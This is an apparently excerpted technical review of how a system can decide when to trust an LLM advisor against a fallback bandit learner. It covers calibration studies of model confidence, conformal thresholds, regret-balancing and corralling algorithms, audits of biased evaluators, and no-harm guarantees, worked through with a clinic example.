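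Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked one model from each of six companies 41 questions about a synthetic set of financial documents, three times each. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol had only the relevant files, it stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers. Its stated confidence averaged 98.5%, but it was right 83% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was much better calibrated at high confidence. When it stated 90% or more, its confidence averaged 94.5% and it was right 95% of the time. When it stated confidence in the 80s, it was right only 65% of the time, so the clinic's 70% learner would be the better choice there, although the 65% figure comes from just 20 answers.

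Sánchez's automatic grader exaggerated some of these gaps by marking some correct answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". With many irrelevant files added, 72% of the six models' wrong answers came with confidence of 80% or more. A provisional regrading lowered this to about 50%.

An advisor's stated confidence can be uninformative on less familiar tasks. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on judging an author's age from a text. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or negatively related to it. The paper also cites evidence that training by reward, a standard late stage in building these models, pushes them towards overconfidence.

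### Tasks of many steps

Models are more overconfident when success depends on a long series of actions. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models write fixes for 100 software problems. A second copy of each model then inspected the finished fix and estimated the chance that it worked.

| Model | Task | Average confidence | Actually right |
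|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | Financial questions, many irrelevant files | 98% | 81% |
| Fable 5 | Financial questions, many irrelevant files | 94% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Software fixes | 73% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Software fixes | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Software fixes | 77% | 22% |

The financial rows cover only answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more.

The estimates for the software fixes also did little to separate good fixes from bad ones, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a standard statistical correction cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.42 to 0.01. This correction rescales the estimates without reordering them, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. A gate could use the corrected estimates to gauge how often this advisor is right, which is about a third of the time, but they would be little help in identifying which fixes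 are correct.

Asking the reviewing copy to look for bugs helped more with Claude Opus 4.5, raising its AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. Checking one model against another was not a safeguard, because the models tended to make the same wrong predictions. Before any work began, all three agreed on whether a fix would succeed for 87% of the problems, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

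Stated confidence can also be more informative at the end of a task than partway through. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five models for their confidence at every step of long web-research tasks. At the last step, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85, better than token probabilities. Halfway through, no signal exceeded 0.60, and even at 90% of the way none reached 0.70. The models often switched to a different line of search, on average 8.5 times per task in one set of questions, so their early confidence was about searches they later dropped. On such tasks, stated confidence can therefore help a gate accept or reject a finished answer, but it is of little use for decisions at every step.

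Letting the advisor decide when to hand over control does not avoid the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so the decisions were still poor. Several models also became more overconfident as a task went on.

Training can improve an advisor's confidence estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained a model on tasks in a simulated household and scored its confidence at each step against the final result. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. From the first step, the trained model could predict which tasks it would fail, though it was worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Predicting which tasks will fail is more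 useful for a gate, because the gate has to choose between the advisor and the learner before the attempt begins.

### Setting a threshold from examples

Conformal prediction turns an unreliable confidence score into a threshold with a guarantee. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it in KnowNo, a system in which an LLM plans for a robot and a human is the fallback. In each scenario the LLM writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option for "not listed". The token probabilities of the five letters serve as confidence scores. In its basic form, the method works as follows:

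1. People label the right option in 400 example scenarios. The score of each example is 1 minus the probability that the LLM gave to the right option.
2. The system sorts the 400 scores. To allow failure in 15% of scenarios, it takes the 341st smallest. Suppose this is 0.8.
3. In a new scenario, it keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the human to choose.

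The guarantee comes from counting ranks. If the new scenario is exchangeable with the examples, meaning that their order carries no information, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 ranks. The right option is in the set if that score is among the lowest 341, which has a probability of at least 341/401, or just over 85%. This argument does not require the LLM's probabilities to be accurate. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, the system still met its 85% target, but it had to ask for help in 86% of scenarios, compared with 67% for a better model.

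The 85% is an average over all scenarios, including those where the robot asks for help. If the robot acts alone in a third of them, all 15 permitted failures per hundred scenarios could fall within that third, making 45% of its unaided actions wrong. The proof also assumes that the human always picks the right option when it is in the set. If a learner that is right 70% of the time replaces the human, the 85% no longer holds for the whole system. The guarantee then limits only the harm from the advisor's errors, because the system carries out wrong advice in at most 15% of cases.

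Exchangeability is the hardest condition to meet. A robot's first action changes what it faces next, so the steps of a task can't be treated as exchangeable examples. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrated on whole tasks, scoring each by the lowest probability the LLM gave to any correct step. With a target success rate of 75%, a real robot arm completed 74% of its sorting tasks, compared with 38% when it never asked for help.

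This solution needs many complete task sequences to calibrate on, and a clinic that learns over 10,000 patients has only one. The gate also changes which cases reach the advisor. Suppose the advisor is right for 90% of easy patients and 30% of hard ones, and the calibration set has equal numbers of each, so its measured accuracy is 60%. As the learner improves, it takes over the easy patients, and the advisor's accuracy on the remaining patients falls towards 30%. The threshold calibrated on the original examples is then wrong, even though the advisor has not changed.

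### Adjusting the threshold during use

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) removes the need for exchangeability by learning the threshold from feedback. Its algorithm, ExAUL, decides whether to give a user an LLM's answer or abstain with "I don't know". It treats each threshold as an action in a bandit problem. In each round it draws a threshold at random, favouring those that have done well, and gives the answer if the answer's confidence score meets that threshold. The user responds with a thumbs up or down. Wrong answers count more heavily against a threshold than abstentions do.

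One response gives information about many thresholds. If the system gives an answer with a score of 0.8, every threshold up to 0.8 would have led to the same answer, so the response applies to all of them. If the system abstains at that score, every threshold above 0.8 would also have led it to abstain. With 100 possible thresholds, this lowers the bound on regret by a factor of about ten.

The user sets α, the highest acceptable share of wrong answers among those given. Lee and colleagues prove that

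wrong answers ≤ α × (answers given) + a term that grows like √T

The bound holds even if an adversary picks each question and its correct answer after seeing all previous rounds. Unlike KnowNo's guarantee, it covers the cases where the system acts on the model's answer. In a system with a fallback learner, abstaining would mean letting the learner act, and α could be the learner's error rate, which was 0.3 in the earlier example.

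The learner's error rate falls as it gathers data, so a fixed α becomes too lenient. The clinic also sees only whether patients recover, so it would have to set α as a limit on failed treatments instead of wrong choices. If the confidence score is useless, the bound can still hold because the system can abstain nearly all the time, but then the advisor has almost no effect.

### Weighing several confident experts

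With several advisors, the system can learn how much weight each one's confidence deserves. *Bandits with Abstention under Expert Advice* (Pasteris, Rumi and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm for this called CBA (confidence-rated bandits with abstentions). In each round, every advisor recommends an action with a confidence between 0 and 1. The system multiplies each confidence by the advisor's weight and adds up the results for each action to get its probability. Any probability left over goes to abstaining, which always earns zero. If the total exceeds one, the system scales the weights down. After seeing the reward, which lies between −1 and 1, it raises or lowers the weights of the advisors who supported the chosen action.

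For K actions besides abstaining, the guarantee is

expected total reward ≥ ρ(u) − Δ(u, w₁)/η − η(12K + 2)T

where u is any fixed set of weights that never pushes the total confidence above one, ρ(u) is what those weights would have earned, Δ measures their distance from the starting weights w₁, and η is the learning rate. Setting every weight in u to zero gives the guarantee against misleading experts. If the starting weights sum to one and the learning rate is well chosen, the system loses at most 2√((12K + 2)T) compared with always abstaining. For two actions that is about 1,020 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.1 per round, and 0.01 per round over a million.

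CBA cannot detect on its own when an expert's confidence is wrong, because it gives each expert one weight for all its recommendations. Suppose an expert states confidence 0.9 in 5,000 rounds where its advice loses 0.5 per round, and 0.1 in 5,000 rounds where its advice gains 0.5 per round. Acting on its stated confidence loses 2,000 in total. CBA can reduce the expert's weight towards zero, which limits the loss but wastes the good advice. A designer who suspects this pattern can add a second expert that gives the same advice with the confidence reversed. Following the second expert would gain 2,000, and with a suitable learning rate the theorem then guarantees CBA a total of at least about 1,150.

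CBA's advantage over the older Exp4 algorithm is largest when the experts are specialists. Suppose ten experts are each fully confident in a different tenth of the rounds, and each gains 500 in those rounds. CBA's guarantee is relative to the 5,000 they earn together, while Exp4's is relative to only 500 because its weights on the experts must sum to one.

The theory fits a clinic less well because handing a patient to the learner does not earn a known reward of zero. CBA's proof also requires that rewards not depend on the system's earlier choices, and a learner that improves with data violates that condition.

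### Building intervals from repeated answers

The fallback learner could also use a model's answers directly, in place of its own confidence intervals. Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need LLMs?*, tested this with an algorithm called LLMP-UCB. In each round, it asks an LLM several times to predict the reward of each action, given the case and the results so far. It then picks the action with the highest value of

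(mean of the predictions) + β × (standard deviation of the predictions)

This looks like the UCB rule, but the second term measures the spread of the model's answers, which can be zero before the system has ever tried the action. If the model predicts a 40% success rate for treatment B every time, B's interval has zero width, and the system may never try it. The repeated errors that Tan and colleagues found would therefore prevent the exploration that could correct them.

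Berdica and colleagues compared the algorithm with LinUCB on simulated film recommendations. They also tested a joint version that asks about all the actions in one prompt. Lower regret is better:

| What determined the reward | LLMP-UCB | Joint version | LinUCB | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features extracted from text | 17.2 | 2.6 | 10.2 | 27.6 |
| An LLM's judgement | 40.0 | 35.6 | 43.2 | 130.4 |
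| Linear function of numbers | 54.2 | 65.7 | 36.6 | 256.2 |
| Polynomial function | 378.6 | 374.2 | 351.9 | 568.2 |
| Piecewise function | 150.0 | 150.0 | 181.6 | 297.2 |
| Sines and exponentials | 23.2 | 103.7 | 23.0 | 297.5 |

The joint version did best when the reward depended on the meaning of text, although its lead was small when an LLM judged the films. LinUCB was better or about equal on three of the four numerical tasks. Each figure is an average of only five runs.

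The researchers also tested classification tasks, including one that sorts bank customers' messages into 77 categories. They gave the numerical learners an embedding of each message, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. These learners often matched or beat the LLM methods with a fraction of the computation. LLMP-UCB needs a separate set of calls for every category, so making ten predictions per category would take 770 calls per message. The LLMs in these tests were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better.

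Berdica and colleagues recommend an LLM when the reward depends on judging what a text means. In doubtful cases, they suggest first running LinUCB on embeddings of several sizes. If LinUCB's accuracy levels off near the LLM's at a small or medium embedding size, the LLM is not worth its cost, and the learner can use the text itself.

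## How can the system learn from results that the advisor is wrong?

The most direct way to test an advisor is to follow its advice and see what happens. A gate can record how patients do under the advisor and under the learner, and stop following the advisor once its results are clearly worse. This works whether or not the advisor is honest or well calibrated. But telling the two apart takes many patients when their results are close, and the gate gets new results for both only while the system still follows both.

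### Comparing two track records

Suppose the clinic tosses a coin for each patient to choose between the advisor and the learner. Without the coin, one of them might have a worse record only because it got sicker patients. The advisor's patients recover 50% of the time because it always recommends A, compared with 70% for the learner, which has already settled on B.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, bounds the chance that the recovery rate observed in n patients misses the true rate by more than ε. The bound is 2e^(−2nε²). Allowing a 2.5% chance of a miss for each source gives

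ε = √(log 80 / (2n))

The two intervals stop overlapping once the gap between the observed rates is larger than 2ε. For a gap of 0.2, this takes about 220 patients per source.

That figure is valid only if the clinic fixes n in advance and checks once. A clinic that checks after every patient and stops at the first separation has many more chances to see one by luck. If two sources are equally good, an ordinary test with a 5% false alarm rate gives a false alarm about 19% of the time with ten equally spaced checks, and 37% with a hundred. With unlimited checks, a false alarm is eventually certain.

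A bound that is valid at all times divides the permitted error among the checks. If the clinic allows a chance of 2.5%/(n(n + 1)) at the nth result, the chances never add up to more than 2.5%, however long the run lasts. The interval then extends

ε = √(log(80n(n + 1)) / (2n))

on each side. The wider intervals take several times as many patients to separate:

| Gap in recovery rate | Patients per source, one planned check | Patients per source, check after every patient |
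|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 220 | 900 |
| 0.05 | 3,500 | 19,300 |

These figures assume that the observed rates equal the true ones, so a real run could finish earlier or later. With the larger gap, the clinic gives A to 900 patients and loses 180 recoveries before it drops the advisor. With the smaller gap, it cannot reach a conclusion within 10,000 patients, although it loses only 250 recoveries to the coin tosses.

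A small overall gap between the advisor and the learner often comes from a larger gap on the patients where they disagree. Suppose they disagree about a quarter of patients, and the learner's choice is better by 0.2 for those patients. The overall gap is then 0.05, and detecting it by comparing complete records would take 38,600 patients. If the clinic compares only the patients on whom the sources disagree, it needs 1,800 of them, which takes 7,200 patients in all. The two sources recommend the same treatment for everyone else, so those patients' results don't help determine which source is better.

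### Results the system never sees

Once the system drops the advisor, it collects no more results from the advisor's recommendations, so it won't detect an improvement if the company behind the model later makes one. A system can also miss a decline. Samani and Atkeson give the example of a system that stops checking an LLM's plans because most have been valid, and so misses it when the plans get worse. In the clinic, a system that followed the advisor for every patient would record fewer recoveries after a bad update. But with no patients treated according to the learner, it could not distinguish worse advice from sicker patients.

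The basic remedy is to keep sending a random share of patients to the source that the system trusts less. Suppose an update leads the rejected advisor to recommend a new treatment that works 90% of the time, while the learner's patients still recover at 70%. If the clinic knows the learner's rate precisely and counts only the advisor's results since the update, it needs about 190 results to detect the improvement. Collecting them takes 9,500 patients if the advisor gets a 2% share, or 1,900 if it gets 10%. If the advisor never improves and keeps recommending A, the clinic loses 40 recoveries per 10,000 patients with the 2% share and 200 with the 10% share.

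The advisor's raw success rate is misleading when the system sends it different shares of different kinds of patients. An advisor that succeeds with 90% of easy patients and 30% of hard ones succeeds with 60% overall when the two groups are equally large. If the system sends it 10% of the easy patients and 90% of the hard ones, then out of 1,000 patients it gets 50 easy and 450 hard ones, of whom 45 and 135 recover. Its raw success rate is then 180 out of 500, or 36%.

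Inverse-probability weighting, which Samani and Atkeson recommend for this problem, divides each recovery by the probability that the patient would go to the advisor:

(45/0.1 + 135/0.9) / 1,000 = 0.6

This weighting works only if the system assigns patients at random with known probabilities. If the system never sends easy patients to the advisor, weighting can't make up for the missing results. Small probabilities also make the estimate noisy, because a recovery after an assignment that had a 1% chance counts as a hundred recoveries.

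Old results can mislead too. Suppose 90% of an advisor's first 5,000 patients recovered, and an update lowers the rate to 50%. The average over all its patients drops below the learner's 70% only after another 5,000 patients. If the system instead multiplies the weight of every old result by 0.999 each time a new one arrives, the average drops below 70% after about 690. But the discounted average is never more precise than an average of about 2,000 equally weighted results, which is too few to confirm a gap of 0.05.

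When the operator knows about an update, Samani and Atkeson advise re-estimating the model's reliability and recording what else changed. They cite a 3D printing system run by LLM agents. When its developers moved the system to a new printer, the agents' documentation also changed, so either the printer or the documentation could have caused a change in performance.

In some problems, the outcome reveals how every source would have done, including those the system didn't follow. The system can then score a source's advice without acting on it, which is called running the source in shadow mode. *Managing Self-Learning Experts under Per-Round Budget Constraints* (Latypov, Suvorikova and colleagues, 2026) studies problems of this kind. It includes clinical decision support among its examples, but whether that example fits depends on the kind of advice. A biopsy can show which of two diagnoses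 was right, whereas a patient's recovery on one treatment does not reveal how the patient would have done on another.

The M-LCB algorithm manages several sources that learn, when the system can train only a few each round. It trains the sources that could still be the best, judging each by the optimistic end of its interval. It then acts on the one of these with the best cautious estimate. The system can therefore improve a doubtful source without using it to choose anyone's treatment.

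A simulator can sometimes estimate the results of options the system didn't try. Samani and Atkeson describe a robot that searches for objects using one of several strategies, some with an LLM and one without. After each search, the robot replays the search offline to estimate what the other strategies would have cost. In simulation, the robot found objects at lower cost with this method than with a UCB rule that learned only from the strategies it had used.

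### Choosing between two algorithms

Agarwal, Luo and colleagues (2016), in *Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms*, explain why it can fail to run a standard bandit algorithm over the advisor and the learner as if they were two slot machines. A slot machine's payouts don't depend on how often it has been played, but a learner improves only with feedback. A learner that would eventually excel can do poorly while it explores, and then be chosen too rarely to become good. Agarwal and colleagues also prove that for some pairs of algorithms, every possible gate has regret proportional to T, even though one of the pair would have had constant regret alone.

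The CORRAL algorithm picks a source at random each round and reduces the probability of sources with high losses. It does this more gradually than EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm that reduces the probability exponentially. If the learner's accumulated loss exceeds the advisor's by 10, after both are multiplied by the gate's learning rate, EXP3 would use the learner in about one round in 22,000, while CORRAL's basic update would use it in one round in 11. CORRAL also raises the learning rate of a source whose probability has become very small, so that its probability can recover quickly if it starts to do well.

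The learner receives feedback with inverse-probability weights. If it had a one in 11 chance of acting, a loss of 1 counts as 11. CORRAL's guarantee therefore requires a stable learner, whose regret grows at most in proportion to this inflation. Most standard bandit algorithms satisfy the condition, some after small changes. For m sources, CORRAL's regret is at most about

√(mT) + m × R(T)

apart from constants and logarithms, where R(T) is the regret bound of the source it competes with. The advisor can be arbitrarily bad. However, the user has to set CORRAL's learning rate from R(T), which is usually unknown. The first term also applies even if one source is perfect. For two sources and 10,000 patients it is 141 recoveries, more than twice the 62 that a UCB learner typically loses alone.

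*Regret Balancing for Bandit and RL Model Selection* (2020) introduced a simpler rule, which always uses the source with the lowest estimated regret so far. A bad source builds up regret quickly, so the system stops using it until the others' estimated regret reaches the same level. The rule requires knowing in advance how much regret the best source would have.

Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues (2020), in *Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL*, instead give each source a claim R(n), a presumed bound on its regret after n rounds. The claim may be false. In each round, the gate uses the source whose claim is currently lowest, which keeps the claims roughly equal. If they are all true, the total regret of m sources is at most about m times the best claim. To catch a false claim, the gate drops source i if some other source j satisfies

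averageᵢ + εᵢ + R(nᵢ)/nᵢ < averageⱼ − εⱼ

If source i's claim is true, the best possible average reward is at most the left side. Source j's results show that it is at least the right side. If the left side is less than the right, the claim must be false, as long as the intervals are valid at all times. The term R(n)/n allows for early exploration, so the test does not drop a learner that is still learning at the expected pace.

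Suppose the claim for each source in the clinic is 2√n, so each gets half the patients. The regret of the advisor that always recommends A exceeds its claim after 100 patients. With the intervals from the coin-toss example, the test drops this advisor after about 1,700, by which time its advice has led to 340 fewer recoveries. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that if the learner's claim is true, total regret still grows no faster than √T, with a multiplier that depends on the number of sources and the size of the learner's claim. This no-harm guarantee is relative to the learner's claimed regret, which may be far higher than its actual regret.

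Permanently dropping a source brings back the problem of missing results, and someone also has to supply the claims. *Data-Driven Online Model Selection With Regret Guarantees* (Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile, 2023) solves both problems. Its algorithm, D³RB, starts with a small claim d√n for each source and doubles d whenever the test contradicts the claim. Because the gate keeps the claims equal, a source with twice the learner's d gets a quarter as many patients as the learner, and one with four times the learner's d gets a sixteenth, but every source keeps getting some patients.

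In the clinic, d for the advisor has to keep rising to cover its steady loss of 0.2 per patient. If d for the learner stays at 1, and leaving noise aside, the advisor decides for about 500 of 10,000 patients and about 1,600 of 100,000. The guarantee is regret of at most about

d × m√T + d² × √(mT)

again apart from constants and logarithms. Here d belongs to the best source, and is large enough to cover that source's actual regret at every point in the run. It can't be below 1, so even a perfect advisor does not bring the bound below √T. An advisor that improves late also counts for little, because its early losses have already raised d. A companion algorithm, ED²RB, estimates d from the current gap in average reward, so its estimate can fall again.

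All these methods treat the learner as a black box that updates only from the rounds it decides. A clinic can do better, because its learner can also update from patients treated on the advisor's recommendation.

### BORA and CALIPER

Two systems for Bayesian optimisation adapt their use of an LLM to its results. *Language-Based Bayesian Optimization Research Assistant (BORA)* (Cissé, Evangelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) runs an ordinary optimiser until its best result has not improved enough for m steps. If the Gaussian process's predictions are still uncertain, BORA consults GPT-4o-mini, which proposes its own experiments when uncertainty is high and picks two of the optimiser's five candidates when it is moderate.

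BORA gives each consultation with the LLM a score of 1 if it produces a new best result. If the LLM's best suggestion falls short of the best result so far by a fraction f, the score is 1/(1 + e^f). Trust starts at 0.9 and is the average of the last three scores. When trust falls, BORA raises m, which sets how long the optimiser waits before the next consultation, by 15 times the fall. The wait gets shorter when trust rises.

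With ten variables, m starts at 7. If the first suggestion is 20% below the record, it scores 0.45, trust falls to 0.675 and m rises to 11. If every later suggestion is equally poor, m reaches 16 after the third and stays there because trust stops changing. BORA therefore keeps consulting an LLM that has never helped, which protects against missing a later improvement but uses up experiments each time.

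Cissé and colleagues tested BORA on six problems with about 100 experiments per run. In a search for a catalyst mixture that produces hydrogen, BORA's cumulative regret was 47% lower than that of ColaBO, an optimiser with a fixed prior belief about where the best settings lie. BORA beat ColaBO on five of the six problems, but this difference was not statistically significant. BORA's rules are designed by hand, so the guarantees for corralling and regret balancing do not cover them. As Samani and Atkeson note, BORA's evidence about the LLM comes only from stalled searches and may not apply at other stages.

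Chen, Ban and Fu (2026), in *CALIPER*, collected all the advice before the search began. An LLM in three expert roles predicted two properties of every candidate molecule. Each measurement can then test every expert's prediction for that molecule, including experts whose advice did not lead to the choice. CALIPER keeps a separate trust score for each expert on each property:

new trust = 0.985 × old trust + 0.45 × c × (0.5 − 0.5 × error²)

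The error is relative to the typical scale of the measurements, and c is a weight that can depend on the expert's stated confidence. The term in brackets cannot go below −2, so a large error lowers trust by at most four times as much as an exact prediction raises it. Because of the factor 0.985, a result loses half its influence after about 46 new ones.

CALIPER also decides whether to use the predictions. For each property, it compares how well three options fit the past measurements: using the predictions with the experts' stated confidence, using them without it, and dropping them. It gives more weight to the options that fit better. If dropping the predictions gets the most weight, the system falls back towards an ordinary Gaussian process.

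Chen and colleagues compared the methods on three sets of molecules by hypervolume, which measures how good a range of trade-offs between the two properties the search has found. Higher is better:

| Molecule set | No advice | LLM predictions always in use | CALIPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESOL | 0.716 | 0.726 | 0.725 |
| FreeSolv | 0.622 | 0.574 | 0.622 |
| Lipophilicity | 0.929 | 0.928 | 0.931 |

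CALIPER's gains over no advice are smaller than the uncertainty from averaging only five runs. Its main benefit was on FreeSolv, where it avoided the harm caused by always using the predictions. In a larger lipophilicity test, it did slightly worse than no advice (0.940 against 0.945).

The fallback also lost some performance in a synthetic test where every expert was misleading. A version with only the trust scores reached 0.426, compared with 0.436 for no advice and 0.392 for always using the predictions, so it prevented about 78% of the damage.

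### When advisors supply the only feedback

So far the clinic has seen whether each patient recovers. Suppose instead that recovery takes years to show, so the clinic learns from ten reviewers who score each treatment soon after the visit. Every reviewer is honest about routine patients, but for the 10% of patients with a severe form of the disease, some reviewers favour a treatment for reasons other than how well it works. *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) studies this kind of contextual bias. A reviewer who is right about every routine patient and wrong about every severe one is right 90% of the time, so a single trust score would hide the problem.

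Ghasemi and Crowley try to prove that no algorithm can solve this from the reviewers' scores alone. They aim to construct two worlds that have identical scores but different best treatments, and the scores in their construction turn out to differ. An honest minority reports the true values, while a biased majority always reports that treatment 2 is better. All reviewers therefore agree in the world where treatment 2 is better, and they split in the other world. A system could be right in both worlds by following the reviewers when they agree and the minority when they split.

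A small change fixes the argument. For severe patients, two reviewers now score A at 0.6 and B at 0.4, two others score A at 0.4 and B at 0.6, and the remaining six give every treatment 1.0. In one world the first pair is honest and A is better, while in the other the second pair is honest and B is better. All ten reviewers give the same scores in both worlds, whatever the system does, so it can't use those scores to tell the worlds apart. It can't use their records on routine patients either, because every reviewer is honest about those patients.

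Let q be the probability that the system gives A to a particular severe patient. It must be the same in both worlds, because the system has seen the same scores. The expected loss is 0.2 × (1 − q) where A is better and 0.2 × q where B is better. These add up to 0.2, so in at least one of the worlds the average loss per severe patient is 0.1 or more. In general, with a gap Δ between the treatments and a share s of disputed patients, regret in the worse world is at least

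½ × Δ × s × T

For the clinic this is 100 recoveries over 10,000 patients, and it grows in proportion to T. No average, median or other way of combining the scores can avoid it. This argument doesn't apply if the clinic knows that most reviewers are honest about severe patients, because it could then follow the majority.

The system can learn that the advisor is wrong if the clinic audits some patients, following them until it knows whether the treatment worked. In the repaired example, a severe patient on A recovers with probability 0.6 in one world and 0.4 in the other. The clinic needs about 37 such results on average to tell the worlds apart with at least 95% reliability. If it audits 5% of patients at random, only one patient in 200 is both severe and audited, so this takes about 7,400 patients. If it audits the same share of patients but chooses only severe ones, it needs only about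 740.

Ghasemi and Crowley's algorithm, CESA-LinUCB, uses random audits to learn when to trust each evaluator. After an audit, it checks which evaluators' scores matched the truth and updates a model that predicts each one's reliability from the context. In every round, it then weights the evaluators' scores by their predicted reliability and passes them to a relative of LinUCB. The stated bound on regret, apart from constants and logarithms, is

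√(T·v/p) + d√T + εT

where p is the audit rate, d is the number of features, v measures how complicated the boundary between honest and biased contexts can be, and ε is the bias that the system tolerates in an evaluator it trusts. Cutting the audit rate to a quarter doubles the first term. The last term grows in proportion to T, so even a small tolerated bias eventually dominates.

The proof includes the loss from rounds when the system trusts a biased evaluator, but not the later errors that can arise because scores from those rounds stay in the learner's data. The formula is therefore better read as a guide to how regret should scale than as a guarantee. It also depends on the audits being sound.

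If the system keeps trusting a biased evaluator, the learner's estimates stay wrong however much data it collects, whereas distrusting an unbiased evaluator loses data and slows learning. Ghasemi and Crowley therefore recommend a cautious threshold for trust.

One test of CESA-LinUCB used synthetic data with ten evaluators. Two were honest, five gave every action a score near 1.0, and three were honest in half of the contexts and reversed the rewards in the other half. In the contexts with reversed rewards, eight of the ten evaluators were therefore unreliable, and the three reversed scores outweighed the two honest ones in any simple average. Regret grew steadily for LinUCB with averaged scores and even faster with the median, but levelled off near 100 for CESA-LinUCB. With audit rates below about 1%, CESA-LinUCB failed to learn which evaluators to trust. Its results improved steeply as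 the audit rate rose to about 5%, and little beyond that.

The mix of evaluators was fixed, and real reviewers may be harder to model. Ghasemi and Crowley also list a learner that uses only the audits as a baseline but report no result for it, so the test doesn't establish how much the evaluators' scores improve on learning from the audits alone.

### Errors that the advisor and its checker share

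Audits are expensive, so a system may use a second model to check the first. Suppose an advisor is wrong in 10% of cases and a checker misses 20% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, wrong advice gets through in 2% of cases. If the checker shares half of the advisor's errors and misses 20% of the rest, wrong advice gets through in 6% of cases.

Models often share mistakes because they have learned from similar data or receive the same context. Chen and colleagues tested several LLMs' estimates of one of the two properties in the lipophilicity set, scaled from 0 to 1. On 50 molecules, Qwen3.6-Flash underestimated it by an average of 0.23, Qwen3.7-Max by 0.30 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 0.37. No matter how the system weights these three models, its combined estimate will be too low by at least 0.23 on average. Trust scores can shift weight towards the least biased model, but the system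 can detect the remaining error only from measurements.

To find out how much two models' errors overlap, the system has to test both on the same cases against the truth, because measuring how often they agree is not enough. For the same reason, a clinic should limit how much it concentrates its audits on cases where its advisors disagree. Auditing those cases speeds up the search for a biased reviewer but never reveals a mistake that all the advisors make. If all the advisors are wrong in 2% of the cases on which they agree, about 150 random audits of those cases have a 95% chance of finding at least one such error.

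## What can be guaranteed however bad the advisor is?

Track records and audits expose a bad advisor only after the system has followed some of its advice. A guarantee limits the loss in advance, for every possible advisor. Researchers call several different guarantees "robust" or "no-harm". Over the clinic's 10,000 patients, some of these guarantees would allow a loss of 20 recoveries and others a loss of 2,000.

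### Five different promises

In the table, R_L(T) is the regret of the learner alone, and N is the number of rounds in which the system follows the advisor. A baseline is an action or rule already in use, with mean reward μ₀.

| Promise | Formula | Loss it allows over 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Regret grows no faster than the learner's worst-case bound | R(T) ≤ C√T for some constant C | 100 if C = 1, 1,000 if C = 10 |
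| Regret is at most a fixed multiple of the learner's | R(T) ≤ c × R_L(T) | 124 if c = 2 |
| Total reward never falls below a set share of the baseline's | μ(a₁) + … + μ(a_t) ≥ (1 − α)μ₀t for every t | 700 if the baseline is B and α = 0.1 |
| The system follows the advisor a limited number of times | N ≤ M | 20 from the advice itself if M = 100 |
| Average regret vanishes in the limit | R(T)/T → 0 as T grows | 2,000 |

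A bound on how fast the loss grows, such as LLINBO-Justify's, does not specify the constant, so it provides little information about any particular run. A guarantee that the system loses at most a fixed multiple c of what the learner alone would lose also covers short runs. The learner alone loses about 31 recoveries among the first 1,000 patients, so with c = 2 the system could lose at most 62 among those patients. However, most such proofs use a multiple of the learner's proven bound rather than its actual loss, and for the clinic that bound is already more than the 2,000 recoveries at stake.

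The baseline promise is relative to a treatment rather than the learner. If the baseline is B, the clinic can give A to 35% of its patients forever and still keep 90% of B's recoveries. A cap on the number of advised rounds limits only the direct harm, because advice can also change what the learner does later. The promise about long-run performance is the weakest, since a system that obeyed the advisor for its first 10,000 patients and never again would satisfy it.

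### Limiting how often the advisor acts

LLINBO-Transient, the gate that picks at random between advisor and learner, has the simplest no-harm proof. The user fixes a schedule of probabilities p_t in advance, and the learner acts on round t with probability p_t.

1. Each round in which the advisor acts costs at most η, so N such rounds cost at most ηN.
2. Each round in which the learner acts costs at most the width of the chosen action's interval.
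3. Every result narrows an interval, including results from advised rounds. The widths in step 2 therefore add up to no more than the learner's usual √T bound.

Together these give

R(T) ≤ ηN + (the learner's bound)

The expected value of N, the number of advised rounds, is the sum of 1 − p_t over all rounds. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that N exceeds this by more than √(T log(2/δ)/2) is at most δ/2. If the expected value is about √T, the advisor can therefore add regret at most proportional to √T. For 10,000 patients, √T is 100, and the clinic would lose 20 recoveries by following the worst advice 100 times. With δ = 0.05, the upper bound on N is 236 patients, which gives a direct loss of up to 47 recoveries.

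Chang and colleagues prove the result for a Gaussian process, where a limit on the size of the unknown function replaces η. The advisor may be hostile, but its advice must not depend on the noise in future results. Their suggested schedule gives the learner every decision after patient 100, so N can never exceed 100. In their 3D-printing trial, they used p_t = 1 − 1/t instead. On average, the advisor then acts on about three of the first ten rounds and about ten of the first 10,000.

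The total does not show which patients bear the losses. Under the suggested schedule, the first 100 patients lose about 13 recoveries if the advisor always recommends A, compared with about 7 under the learner alone. If the clinic also had a treatment that never works and the advisor always recommended it, the first 100 patients would lose about 47 of the 70 recoveries that B would have given them.

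The theorem also permits a schedule with an expected 10√T advised rounds, which has the same growth rate. In the clinic, that could mean following the advisor for all of the first 1,000 patients, with 200 fewer of them recovering.

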